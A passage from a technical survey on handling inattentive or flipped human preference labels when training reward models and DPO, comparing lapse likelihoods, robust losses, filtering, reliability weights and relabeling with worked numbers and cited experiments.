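Filtering had no effect when the same model wrote both answers, because every user then picks "A" half the time, however attentive they are, and the filter removes a random fifth of the users. In a wider set of eight tests, with two starting models, two sets of prompts and two distributions of attentiveness, filtering raised the win rate every time, by 1 to 8 points.

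The size of these gains is uncertain. Keeping the top 80% of users by true η lowers the average lapse rate only from 25% to about 19%, yet the win rate rose by 7 to 9 points. In another test with the same starting model, prompts and pair of models, the unfiltered labels had a lapse rate of about 18% but gave a win rate of only 63%. Labels with similar lapse rates gave win rates four points apart, which suggests that chance differences between training runs are as large as many of the reported gains.

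A bigger limitation is that the users behaved exactly as the filter assumes. Each had a constant η, picked either option with equal probability when lapsing, and otherwise chose according to one reward model shared by all users, which also scored the results. The experiment shows that the method works if its model of users is right, but it can't show whether real users fit that model.

The method also works best where the labels are least needed. At μ = 0.98, a company could mark A's answer as better every time and agree with the reward model on 98% of pairs, whereas the simulated users agreed with it on about 88%. At μ = 0.74, the users' labels do add information, but the users are harder to tell apart.

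### When surveys can separate the careless

Survey researchers have more experience with models that sort people into attentive and careless groups. Many of these models work like the response-time model of Ulitzsch and colleagues but use only the answers. *A Beta Mixture Model for Careless Respondent Detection in Visual Analogue Scale Data* (Zhang, Domingue and colleagues, 2025) explains that the careless group is deliberately given little structure so that it can fit many different ways of answering carelessly.

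Uglanova, Nagy and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding*, tested when such a model can separate the groups. They simulated surveys of 500 people with 5, 10 or 20 five-point items, in which 10% of respondents were careless or none were. The careless ones gave the same answer throughout, answered at random, or favored certain parts of the scale. Across 240 conditions, with 200 datasets each, the results depended on the questionnaire:

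- When nobody was careless, model comparison never favored the version with a careless group.
- With five items that all pointed the same way and drew similar answers, the estimated share of careless people rose to as much as 14%.
- When careless people repeated one answer and all items pointed the same way, the estimate fell as low as 6%, and longer questionnaires made it worse.
- The model correctly cleared more than 90% of attentive people in every condition, but its success at catching careless ones varied widely.

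Uglanova and colleagues recommend at least ten items, some of them negatively worded, that differ clearly in how readily people agree with them. They suggest 20 varied items for classifying individuals when all items are worded in the same direction. In comparison tasks, shuffling the sides is roughly equivalent to negative wording, since it exposes anyone who always clicks left, and mixing easy and hard pairs is roughly equivalent to varying the items. But a choice between two outputs gives less information than an answer on a five-point scale, so annotators probably need to judge more pairs than these item counts.

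Uglanova and colleagues also applied the model to 2,076 American adults who had filled in a personality questionnaire through four online platforms. On the extraversion items, it classed 47% of people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk as attentive, against 88% from Prolific. Attention checks gave a much smaller difference, 86% against 97%. They take the model's closer link with platform as support for it, since other research has found poor data on Mechanical Turk, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove the model measures carelessness better than the checks do. Its classifications correlated only weakly with the number of checks passed (0.11 to 0.20).

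The questionnaire had five scales, and the model classified people separately on each. It classified about 8% of people as careless on all five, far more than the 0.03% expected if the classifications were unrelated. It classified another 29% as attentive on some scales and careless on others. Some of this variation must be classification error, but people's attention probably also changed during the questionnaire.

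### Lapses that come in spells

The lapse likelihood assumes that an annotator is equally likely to lapse on every comparison, regardless of whether they lapsed on the previous one. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, instead used a hidden Markov model. In this model, the animal is always in one of several states, each with its own rule for choosing, and the probability of the next state depends on the current one. The ordinary lapse model is the special case with two states in which the probability of the next state does not depend on the current one.

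They fitted the model to 37 mice that turned a wheel to report which side of a screen showed a pattern. A model with three states described the mice much better than the ordinary lapse model did. In the engaged state, the mouse followed the stimulus closely, and in the two biased states it strongly favored left or right. The median mouse was engaged on 69% of trials. An engaged spell typically lasted 24 trials and a biased one 12 or 13. If lapses were independent and made up 20% of trials, a run of them would average 1.25 trials. One mouse was right on 80% of trials overall, but on 90% when engaged and about 60% when not.

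When lapses come in spells, the labels around a vote help show whether it was a lapse. Suppose an annotator is disengaged for 20 comparisons at a time and engaged for 180, on average, so that λ is 10%, and every pair has a gap of 3. As before, a vote for the worse output, taken alone, has a 54% chance of being a lapse. If the five choices before it and the five after it all went to the better output, the chance falls to 2%. If the second and fourth choices on each side went to the worse output instead, it rises to 99%. A developer who kept the order of the labels could therefore drop the labels from a spell of likely inattention instead of everything the annotator labeled.

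It is less clear that people lapse in this way. Ashwood and colleagues also fitted data from 27 people who compared patterns of moving dots, and models with two or three states outperformed the ordinary lapse model for 24 of them. But in the two-state model, people were fairly engaged in both states and differed between them mainly in which answer they favored. The switches between states therefore look more like shifts in bias than lapses of attention.

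There was also little sign of fatigue. Mice in a second experiment did worst at the start of a session, needed 50 trials or more to warm up, and showed no consistent decline at the end. Ashwood and colleagues note that the sessions may have been too short for the mice to get tired. Annotators work much longer shifts and may tire, but a model that only allows attention to decline could still fail to capture a slow start.

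### Lapses made on purpose

The same behavior can have a different cause. Pisupati and colleagues, whose rats lapsed more when the evidence was ambiguous, changed the rewards to test their theory that rats lapse in order to explore. When they made the reward for a correct choice on the right 1.5 times larger, three rats made fewer errors on the easiest right-turn trials but not on the easiest left-turn trials. When they shrank that reward for three other rats, errors rose, again only on right-turn trials. A rat that isn't looking can't know which kind of trial it is in, so inattention should have changed the error rates on both. On trials where a light showed where the reward was, the rats were right about 99% of the time.

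The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Ashwood and colleagues suggest that the disengaged states may themselves be periods of exploration. Annotators seldom get a reward for each right answer, so the nearest equivalent might be someone who clicks at random for ten minutes to find out whether anyone notices. This person's λ would depend on whether anyone did, and an estimate from the first week might be badly wrong by the second.

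### Making λ depend on the session and the text

A developer who suspects that attention falls with fatigue or with long outputs can put both into the model. The log odds of a lapse then become a sum:

log(λ/(1 - λ)) = aⱼ + b × (comparisons so far) + c × (words in both outputs)

Here aⱼ is the annotator's own tendency to lapse, and the fit estimates b and c from all annotators together. Suppose λ is 5% for a short pair at the start of a session, and its log odds rise by 1 per hundred comparisons and by 0.7 per 500 words. After a hundred comparisons, λ is 13% for a short pair and 37% for a pair that is 1,000 words longer.

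Cai and Li mention dependence on length as a natural extension of their model. The two ideas about time can also be combined. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* extends the hidden Markov model so that outside conditions change the chance of switching states. In its model, mice have two engaged and two disengaged states. The mice mostly used left-leaning strategies when the left side was more often correct, so some of what looks like a careless habit may be a sensible response to the task.

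The data have to include the annotator's identity, the time or order of each judgment, and the length of the outputs. The pairs should also be shown in random order, because if the software leaves the hardest ones until last, errors caused by their difficulty will look like a decline in attention.

The developer most needs easy pairs of every length and at every stage of the session. Without them, the developer can't distinguish a λ that grows with output length from smaller reward gaps between long outputs. Detecting a rise in the lapse rate from 5% early in the shift to 15% late in it, at two standard errors, takes about 150 golden questions at each end. That is too many for one annotator, but fifty annotators would need to answer only three each at each end. The developer can therefore learn how attention changes for the group long before learning how it changes for any one person.

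### Dissent that looks like carelessness

All the models that estimate η from ordinary choices measure attention by an annotator's agreement with a shared reward or a shared preference for model A. An annotator who reads every word but disagrees will therefore get a low η.

An annotator might share the crowd's taste on 80% of pairs and have the opposite taste on the other 20%, perhaps all pairs about how blunt an answer should be. If the reward gaps are 2 in either direction, this annotator sides with the crowd on 73% of pairs, exactly as often as someone who has the crowd's taste on every pair but lapses on 40% of comparisons. The fit gives both annotators an η of 0.6.

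Crowd-BT can also reverse an annotator's votes. Someone who disagrees with the crowd on 80% of pairs gets an η of -0.6, and the fit counts their vote for one output as evidence for the other. This recovers useful labels if the person misread the instructions, but if they meant what they chose, their votes count against the outputs they prefer.

Giving dissenting annotators less weight changes the learned reward. If 70% of annotators prefer the blunter of two answers by a gap of 2 and the other 30% prefer the gentler one just as strongly, plain Bradley-Terry puts the blunt answer ahead by 0.63. Without the minority, the gap is 2. As the minority loses weight, the fitted reward moves toward the majority, which makes the minority look even more careless. A developer may have good reasons to follow the majority, but an estimate of attentiveness is a poor basis for that decision.

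Cai and Li's filter has the same problem. An attentive user who likes the weaker model's shorter answers enough to pick each model half the time gets an η of zero. The simulated users all had the same taste, so the experiment couldn't measure how much harm this does. Survey models share the weakness, since any responses the attentive model doesn't explain are put in the careless group. Uglanova and colleagues warn that people with extreme traits may be especially likely to be put there, because someone who truly agrees with every item looks like someone who ticks the same box throughout.

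Other data distinguish the two annotators. The table compares them for η = 0.6, assuming that each makes a fresh choice every time a pair appears.

| | Attentive dissenter | Lapses on 40% of comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sides with the crowd, all pairs | 73% | 73% |
| Sides with the crowd, pairs about bluntness | 12% | 73% |
| Sides with the crowd, other pairs | 88% | 73% |
| Right on golden questions that nobody disputes | nearly 100% | 80% |
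| Makes the same choice when a pair comes back | 79% | 60% |
| Agrees with another annotator of the same kind | 79% | 60% |

The rows on bluntness need no extra labels. The developer can fit a second reward for people who might dislike bluntness and check whether it predicts the annotator's choices better than lapses do. With 50 labels from the dissenter, ten of them about bluntness, the second reward typically makes the choices about 60,000 times as probable as the lapse explanation does. With ten labels, the factor is only about 9. This works even if nobody else judged the same pairs, because the reward model can identify the topic. But the developer has to suspect the right topic, because a search through hundreds of topics will turn up some that seem to fit a careless annotator by chance.

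People who follow a shortcut, such as always picking the longer output, are the hardest to distinguish from dissenters. They look like dissenters in the last two rows of the table, and a second reward would predict their choices very well. The developer has to rely on response times and on golden questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Almost none of this is possible with ordinary users, who see no golden questions or repeats and may judge only a few pairs each. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by field, giving chemists and mathematicians separate values of μ, or predicting a user's μ by running a reward model on that user's prompts and answers. Either method would help if users differ in what they ask, but not if a chemist wants something different from other chemists, because the group's μ and the reward model both describe what most people prefer.

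## Robust losses for preference labels that may be wrong

A developer can't estimate each person's attentiveness if the dataset doesn't record who gave each label, or if most people gave only a few. A robust loss can still limit the damage from wrong labels. The losses below differ in how they treat a label that contradicts the model. Such a label can affect the reward as strongly as in plain Bradley-Terry training, affect it less, have no effect, or be treated as a preference for the other output.

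In the formulas, m is the model's score for the chosen output minus its score for the rejected one. If the annotator chooses the output that the model scores 6 points lower, m = -6. The ordinary loss for both reward models and DPO is L(m) = log(1 + exp(-m)).

### Losses that assume one flip rate

Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, smooths the labels. Its loss is

(1 - ε) L(m) + ε L(-m)

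With ε = 0.05, the loss gives 95% of each label's weight to the chosen output and 5% to the other. The loss on each pair is therefore lowest when the chosen output's reward is higher by ln 19, or about 2.94. This keeps the gap from growing without limit once the model has memorized a label, whether the label is right or wrong.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that the conservative loss is an upper bound on the loss under the lapse likelihood with ε = λ/2. The two losses have different minima, though. Conservative DPO smooths labels that already contain flips, so it compresses the gaps a second time. With a true gap of 4 and λ = 0.1, plain Bradley-Terry fits a gap of 2.65 and conservative DPO fits 2.10.

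Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues introduce, subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

((1 - ε) L(m) - ε L(-m)) / (1 - 2ε)

If a label is flipped, m changes sign, so L(m) and L(-m) swap places in the formula. Averaged over flipped and unflipped labels, the terms in L(-m) cancel and leave L(m), the loss on the label an attentive person would have given. The formula is therefore unbiased, provided the developer knows ε. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation.

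Symmetric losses don't require ε at all. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(-m) is the same constant K for every m. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(m)). When labels flip at rate ε, the average loss becomes

(1 - ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(-m) = (1 - 2ε) ℓ(m) + εK

Label flips therefore only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the best-fitting model stays the same for any ε below one half. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to train both reward models and language models.

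The table compares the losses for ε = 0.05. The last column assumes λ = 0.1 and enough votes on the pair to make sampling error negligible.

| Loss | Gradient from a label that contradicts a gap of 1 | Gradient from a label that contradicts a gap of 6 | Fitted gap when the true gap is 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.73 | 1.00 | 2.65 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.68 | 0.95 | 2.10 |
| Robust DPO | 0.79 | 1.05 | 4.00 |
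| Lapse likelihood | 0.61 | 0.04 | 4.00 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.20 | 0.002 | no finite value |

Robust DPO and the lapse likelihood both recover the true gap, but the lapse likelihood gives a suspicious label almost no weight, while robust DPO gives it more weight than Bradley-Terry does. Robust DPO also gives correct labels more weight and relies on them to outweigh the wrong ones. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that when a label is flipped, their method updates more aggressively in the wrong direction.

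Robust DPO cancels the effect of flipped labels only on average. On a pair with a fitted gap of 6, the loss on an unflipped label is 0.0025, but robust DPO's estimate of that loss has a standard deviation of 1.45. With one label per pair, robust DPO also does nothing to stop memorization, because its loss on a memorized label falls without limit as the gap grows.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 - 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO on clean data. When ε = λ/2, this equals 1/(1 - λ)², the factor by which lapses increase the number of labels needed on close calls. The factor is 1.23 at ε = 0.05 and 25 at ε = 0.4.

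They also object to the lapse likelihood because its average loss differs from the loss on clean labels. This difference is real but harmless, because maximum likelihood under a correct model still finds the right gap, as the table shows.

With the sigmoid loss, any majority for one output, whether 51% or 99%, favors making the reward gap between the two outputs as large as possible, so the size of the learned gap depends only on when training stops and on other limits on the model. Nishimori and colleagues accept this and guarantee the ranking of outputs rather than the size of the gaps. They prove that if the learned reward ranks all outputs as the true reward does, the model that RLHF trains on it earns more true reward than the starting model, though not necessarily as much as possible.

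In their main test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, after reversing each label with 40% probability. A sentiment classifier then scored the model's reviews. Robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while DPO on the noisy labels reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the conservative loss scored 0.87, better than the ordinary loss (0.78) but worse than the robust one (0.94). If annotators guess at random when they lapse, a flip rate of 40% would take a lapse rate of 80%, so the test is weak evidence about how these losses perform when ordinary inattention flips perhaps a few percent of labels.

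### Losses that silence strong contradictions

Statisticians call an estimator redescending if an observation loses its influence as it becomes more extreme. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove that DPO, conservative DPO and robust DPO all lack this property. The lapse likelihood, which they did not test, has it. Their own method, Hölder-DPO, gets it by multiplying a label's DPO gradient by

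(1 / (1 + exp(-m)))^γ

which is the model's probability for that label, raised to a power γ above zero. With γ = 1/2, a label that contradicts a gap of 6 keeps 5% of its gradient.

Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of flipped labels without any clean data. The estimate assumes that nearly every flipped label is very improbable under the true model. Lapses on close comparisons violate this assumption because both labels are about equally probable. On such a pair, a flipped label keeps about 70% of its gradient.

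*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines a milder loss with filtering. The loss is a weighted sum of the DPO loss and the sigmoid loss, with the sigmoid part weighted 14 times as heavily in the main experiments. Its gradient is about 1 when the model scores both answers equally and 0.26 when the label contradicts a score gap of 6. During training, ROPO also discards the 20% of labels with the highest loss. To make up for the lost data, the model writes new answers to the same prompts, and ROPO treats these as worse than the original answers.

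Liang and colleagues assume that every label flips with the same probability. They trained Mistral-7B on comparisons of summaries and had GPT-4 judge the results against the preferred summaries in the dataset. With 40% of labels reversed, ROPO won 76% of the time and DPO 50%. But ROPO also led 79% to 63% with no added flips, so some of its advantage may come from the new answers rather than from how it handles wrong labels. They tested the loss by itself on another dataset, where it raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3% with 40% of labels reversed and lowered it from 90.6% to 89.2% with none reversed.

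Filtering discards many good labels. In one test, 40% of the labels with the highest ROPO loss had not been flipped. If inattention flips only 5% of labels and ROPO discards 20%, at least three quarters of the discarded labels will be unflipped. Many of those will be honest votes for the worse output, and removing them makes the gap between the outputs look larger than it is.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, filter out the pairs whose reversal would change training most, without judging whether their labels are correct. This is a better defense against sabotage than against tired annotators' mistakes.

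### A separate shift for each label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each comparison its own shift δ. Their method, R3M, replaces L(m) with L(m + δ) and adds a penalty κ|δ|, which keeps most shifts at zero. For a fixed reward model, the best shift is

δ = max(ln(1/κ - 1) - m, 0)

When the model gives a label low probability, a positive shift accounts for part of the mismatch. This caps the label's gradient at κ but does not remove it, so a wrong label always keeps some influence.

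The cap also applies to close calls. In the example with a true gap of 4 and λ = 0.1, κ = 0.25 restores the gap almost exactly. But the same κ gives a pair that splits 55 to 45 a gap of 1.36, when its true gap is about 0.2. At that setting, every label on a close call gets a positive shift, whether the label is right or wrong.

Bukharin and colleagues assume that the share of wrong labels shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. But people who lapse on 10% of comparisons do so in a dataset of any size. The paper's theorem on reward accuracy also sets κ to 1, in the units used here. The formula above then makes every shift zero, so the guarantee applies equally to plain Bradley-Terry.

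R3M's gains in the experiments were moderate. With Llama-2 7B, its win rate against the starting model was 64.1% on dialogue and 62.1% on summaries, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for DPO. Each figure comes from 800 prompts judged by Claude 3 Sonnet, so the differences are less than two standard errors. In a simulation with a walking robot, the researchers reversed the quarter of labels with the largest true reward gaps. The robot then earned 9% of the reward it would have earned with the true reward function without R3M, and only 21% with R3M.

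### A flip rate that depends on the pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* keeps the lapse likelihood but gives every pair its own flip probability ε. The log odds of a flip are a weighted sum of features: the average length of the two outputs, their difference in length, how improbable the text is under the language model, and the model's scores. Training alternates between updating these weights and updating the language model. A label has no effect when its estimated ε is 0.5, and above that it is treated as evidence for the other output.

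The tests favored the method. A randomly chosen rule based on the features determined which labels were reversed, and the method then estimated the flip rate from length alone. With 40% of labels reversed, Llama-3.1-8B trained with the method predicted 78.9% of clean labels correctly, compared with 65.0% with DPO and 64.0% with robust DPO. However, the rule reversed every label it selected, whereas coin-toss lapses reverse only half the labels on average, even if the annotator never looks. A developer concerned about lapses could therefore cap ε at 0.5, which is the same as making λ a function of length.

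### Reliability weights

Luo and colleagues (October 2026) estimate a weight w between 0 and 1 for each label. Under their model, the probability of the observed label is

w / (1 + exp(-m)) + (1 - w) / (1 + exp(m))

At w = 1 the formula is Bradley-Terry, at w = 1/2 the label carries no information, and at w = 0 the label is treated as a preference for the other output. If every label has the same weight, 1 - λ/2, the formula is the lapse likelihood.

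With a separate weight for every label, the model could explain any data, so the method penalizes weights below 1. The penalty applies to -log w. It rises steeply at first and then flattens, so that even w = 0 has a finite cost. This lets most labels keep a weight of exactly 1. Training starts with ordinary DPO and then repeats these steps:

1. Divide every m by a robust estimate of the spread of m across the dataset, to get z.
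2. Keep w = 1 for every label with z above -c, where the cut c is a constant that the developer chooses.
3. For a label with z below -c, compute t = tanh(|z|/2) and set w to ρ(1 + t) / (2t(1 + ρ)) or to 1, whichever is smaller. Here ρ is the slope of the penalty at the label's current weight, which is exp(c) - 1 on the first pass.
4. Update the language model with the new weights.

A second constant determines where the penalty becomes flat. Once a label's weight falls below that point, ρ is zero and the next update sets w to 0, which reverses the label. With the settings Luo and colleagues used for language models, a label two spreads below zero starts with a weight of 0.66 and settles at 0.64. The lapse likelihood would give that label the same weight if its λ were 0.72. Even the most suspect labels settle at 0.54, so these settings never reverse a label.

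### The limit on detecting a single flip

No method of this kind can reliably find every flip unless the gaps are large. With one label on a pair with a gap of d, the probability of misjudging whether the label was flipped is about exp(-|d|), even for someone who knows d exactly. Across n such comparisons, the expected number of mistakes is about n exp(-|d|), which falls below one only when |d| exceeds ln n. Luo and colleagues prove that gaps slightly larger than ln n are enough to recover every flip. If instead a fixed share of the gaps stays below some constant, and flips are as common as correct labels, the probability of finding every flip goes to zero as the dataset grows.

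For 20,000 comparisons, ln n is about 10. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 10 means that attentive people would pick the worse output about once in 22,000 comparisons. Few pairs of chatbot answers are that clear. If every gap were 4 and half the labels were reversed, the best possible rule would still misjudge about 360 of the 20,000.

Luo and colleagues also prove that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, their method finds the right direction and most of the detectable flips even when a fixed share of labels is flipped. The proof requires that the initial DPO fit already point in nearly the right direction and that the true reward gaps grow faster than ln n. The guarantee doesn't cover the language-model settings or the scale of the reward. The scale can be learned only from close calls, where flips look the same as honest disagreement.

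### Simulations with known flips

Luo and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with known rewards. They tuned every method on a set of clean labels, which a real developer would seldom have. The table gives the error in the estimated feature weights, relative to the size of the true weights, after labels were randomly flipped.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
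| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry on the true labels | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Bradley-Terry on the observed labels | 0.162 | 0.364 | 0.563 | 0.872 |
| Robust DPO's loss | 0.445 | 0.219 | 0.303 | 0.667 |
| Lapse likelihood | 0.311 | 0.212 | 0.289 | 0.634 |
| Reliability weights | 0.178 | 0.227 | 0.285 | 0.612 |

Copas's form of the lapse likelihood performs almost as well as the reliability weights. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, its error is 0.385, compared with 0.381 for the weights. It does slightly better than the weights at a flip rate of 10%, which already means a lapse rate of 20%. Its poor result without flips is probably an artifact of tuning, since with ε = 0 it would be the same as Bradley-Terry.

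Another simulation reversed 5% or 10% of labels, but only on pairs with a gap of at least 3.5. Luo and colleagues give a careless click as an example of such an error. The reliability weights flagged 95% of the reversed labels and 0.8% of the others. A shift like R3M's flagged 99% of the reversed labels and 35% of the others. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which estimates whether each label is right, flipped or a tie, flagged 99% and 15%.

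Identifying the flipped labels barely improved the estimate of the reward's direction. The angle between the estimated and true weights was 0.092 radians with reliability weights, 0.093 with the lapse likelihood, which doesn't flag individual labels, and 0.150 with plain Bradley-Terry.

### Results on a language model

Luo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback after reversing up to 30% of the labels at random. A reward model judged the answers to 2,000 prompts. The table gives each method's win rate against DPO on the original labels, averaged over three training runs.

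| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | not tested | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | not tested | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| *PLC-DPO* | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Conservative and robust DPO both used the true flip rate, but conservative DPO still did worse than no correction. The reliability weights and *PLC-DPO* beat DPO on the original labels at every flip rate.

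The two methods probably did not beat DPO by finding the wrong labels. The reliability weights flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others. At a flip rate of 10%, only a quarter of the flagged labels had been flipped. *PLC-DPO* corrected flipped labels no more often than the rest, and it did equally well. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added, although UltraFeedback has errors of its own.

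The methods may differ mainly in how far they move the model from its starting point. More training helped: a model trained for one pass over the original labels won 38% of the time against one trained for two. Conservative DPO, which shrinks the reward gaps between preferred and rejected responses, did worst.

The methods ranked differently on accuracy. With 30% of labels flipped, conservative DPO predicted 67% of clean labels correctly, and the reliability weights predicted 61%. The language-model experiment did not include the lapse likelihood, so it is unknown whether the separate weights improve on a single fixed λ.

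### Why a lapse should not be reversed

Most of these methods assume that a wrong label is the opposite of what the annotator would have chosen. That is true when someone hits the wrong button, and reversing the label then recovers their judgment. But an annotator who chose at random made no judgment, so if the developer reverses that label, the model's guess is recorded as a human judgment.

This distorts the reward even if the developer knows exactly which judgments were lapses. Suppose 1,000 people compare two outputs with a true gap of 0.2, and 100 of them toss a coin. Of the 900 attentive people, about 495 choose the better output, and so do 50 of the others. The remaining 50 lapses go to the worse output. The developer can treat those 50 labels in several ways:

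| Treatment of the 50 lapses that went to the worse output | Fitted gap |
| --- | --- |
| Keep them | 0.18 |
| Discard them | 0.30 |
| Reverse them | 0.38 |

Keeping the labels is the most accurate choice here because the 50 lapses that happened to favor the better output are still in the data and nearly balance the lapses that favored the worse one. A method that acts only on labels that contradict the model removes one group and keeps the other. On a pair with a gap of 4, keeping, discarding and reversing those labels give estimates of 2.65, 4.06 and 4.11 respectively, so discarding or reversing helps when the better output is obvious.

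The lapse likelihood avoids the problem because it also allows for lapses among labels that agree with the model. Among methods that weight each label separately, reliability weights come closest when the settings prevent reversal, because a weight near 1/2 makes a suspect label nearly uninformative. But labels that agree with the model keep a weight of 1.

### Errors that depend on length or difficulty

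If annotators lapse more often on long or difficult pairs but still choose either answer with equal probability when they do, a loss with one ε corrects too much on the easy pairs and too little on the hard ones. Symmetric losses cope better because each pair's flip rate only changes how much the pair counts, so the developer doesn't need to know the rate. For example, a long pair with a lapse rate of 25% counts 0.75 times as much as it would without lapses. Letting ε depend on length can also correct the scale, provided that some of the long pairs have an obvious answer.

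An annotator who always picks the longer output is a harder case, because all the flips fall on pairs where the longer output is worse. The length features in *When Human Preferences Flip* can't represent this habit because they stay the same when the two outputs are swapped. They can make flips more likely on pairs with long outputs, but they can't make flips toward the longer output more likely than flips toward the shorter one.

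Nishimori and colleagues prove that unequal flip rates for the two positions are equivalent to an equal rate, which covers annotators who habitually click left. They also mention an annotator who favors GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. The result doesn't seem to cover that case, because the flips all fall on pairs where GPT-3's answer is better, whichever position it appears in, and the proof requires flip rates below one half.

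A symmetric loss doesn't correct a bias toward longer answers when two answers are close in quality, because it favors the majority label, and most annotators may choose the longer answer even when it is slightly worse.

Methods that look for contradictions fail on biased labels because the model learns the bias from those same labels, which then no longer contradict it. Luo and colleagues simulated flips that depended on a feature unrelated to quality. With 10% of labels flipped, the estimated direction was off by 16 degrees with plain Bradley-Terry, 14 with reliability weights and 9 when trained on the true labels. With 40% flipped, every method they tested was off by about 58 degrees.

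A developer who suspects that inattentive annotators tend to pick the longer answer can model this habit by replacing λ/2 in the likelihood with λ times the probability that an inattentive annotator would make the recorded choice, given the lengths of the two answers. Distinguishing this habit from a real preference for long answers again requires golden questions in which the longer answer is plainly worse.

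## Choosing a remedy and testing its effect on the trained model

A developer who knows which annotators are careless can discard their labels, give them less weight, or pay for new labels. To compare these remedies, suppose 400 annotators each judge the same pair once, a fifth of them with η = 0.2 and the rest with η = 0.98. The table shows how much information their labels give about the reward gap, as an equivalent number of fully attentive labels, when the developer fits the lapse likelihood.

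| Treatment | Close call | Reward gap of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pool all labels, using the average η | 272 | 52 |
| Discard the careless fifth | 307 | 202 |
| Weight each label by its annotator's η | 311 | 202 |

On the close call, the average η is 0.824, so the pooled labels are worth 400 × 0.824², or 272. Discarding the careless fifth leaves 320 × 0.98², or 307.3. The ideal weights on a close call are proportional to η, so a careless label counts about a fifth as much as a careful one. With those weights, the 80 careless labels add only 80 × 0.2², or 3.2, to the 307.3 from the careful labels.

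Discarding the careless fifth's labels helps much more on the clear pair, where about 41 people choose the worse output and 32 of them belong to that fifth. Plain Bradley-Terry fits a gap of 2.17 to everyone's labels and 3.56 to the labels left after the discard.

### When filtering stops paying

If the careless fifth had η = 0.5 instead of 0.2, the information on the close call would be 313 with pooling, still 307 with discarding, and 327 with weighting. On close calls, discarding this fifth gives more information than pooling only if their η is below 0.46. For a single annotator, the threshold is half of everyone else's η. But on the pair with a gap of 4, discarding people with η = 0.5 would raise the information from 81 to 202, so the right cut-off depends on which pairs matter.

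Filters also remove some careful annotators. In the original example, a filter that removes 80 annotators has to catch at least 56 of the 80 careless ones to beat pooling on close calls. A filter that catches all 80 but also removes 38 careful annotators loses that advantage entirely. Weighting has no such threshold, but it needs an estimate of η for each annotator. When careless annotators are as careless as in this example, simply discarding them is nearly as good as weighting. Cai and Li's filter of this kind raised win rates in all eight of their main tests.

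### When a second label is the better purchase

The developer can spend money for new labels on pairs that already have one or on new pairs. New pairs also show the reward model more of the prompts and outputs that it will have to score. Suppose the developer wants to know how much people value some feature, such as a cited source. The gap it produces varies from pair to pair with standard deviation s, and preparing a new pair costs c times as much as one label. On close calls, m labels on each of n pairs give an estimate of the average gap with a variance of about

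(s² + 4/(mη²)) / n

With a fixed budget, n is proportional to 1/(c + m), and two labels per pair beat one when

c > s²η²/2

For s = 1, a second label is worth buying only if c exceeds 0.50 when everyone is attentive, 0.34 when η is 0.824, and 0.13 when η is 0.5. Careless annotators therefore lower the c at which second labels become worthwhile, but second labels are never worthwhile if new pairs are free. A language model can usually write two answers for much less than it costs to have a person read them, so one label per pair is the better default unless experts have to write the prompts.

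Research on classification supports the same conclusion. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) prove that labeling many examples once is better than labeling fewer examples repeatedly when worker quality is above a threshold. Their method also estimates each worker's error rates from single labels by comparing them with the predictions of the model being trained. In simulations, *ActiveLab* (2023) found that relabeling helped more as annotators got noisier and appeared vital above 20% label noise. In pairwise comparisons where annotators choose at random when they lapse, it would take a 40% lapse rate to produce that much noise.

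A second label is most useful when the first contradicts a confident model. With λ = 0.1 and a predicted gap of 4, only 6.6% of labels contradict the model, so relabeling those pairs raises the labeling cost by 6.6%. Each new label changes the odds that the model has the order right, rather than reversed, by a factor of 14. At a predicted gap of 0.2, the factor is only 1.2.

The developer has to keep both labels. If the new label replaces the old one, the worse output wins only when both annotators choose it. Plain Bradley-Terry then estimates a true gap of 4 as 5.4, and a true gap of 0.2 as 1.3. With both labels in the data, the votes on each pair split in the same proportions as before, on average, and the lapse likelihood still recovers the true gaps.

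### Removing suspect labels or flipping them

When developers don't know which annotators were careless, they often use other models to identify suspect labels. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the cleaned and original versions of four datasets and scored the results with a separate reward model. In one method, they checked each label against the judgments of six public reward models. The table gives the average score when they removed or flipped every label that a majority of these models disagreed with.

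| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect labels removed | Suspect labels flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
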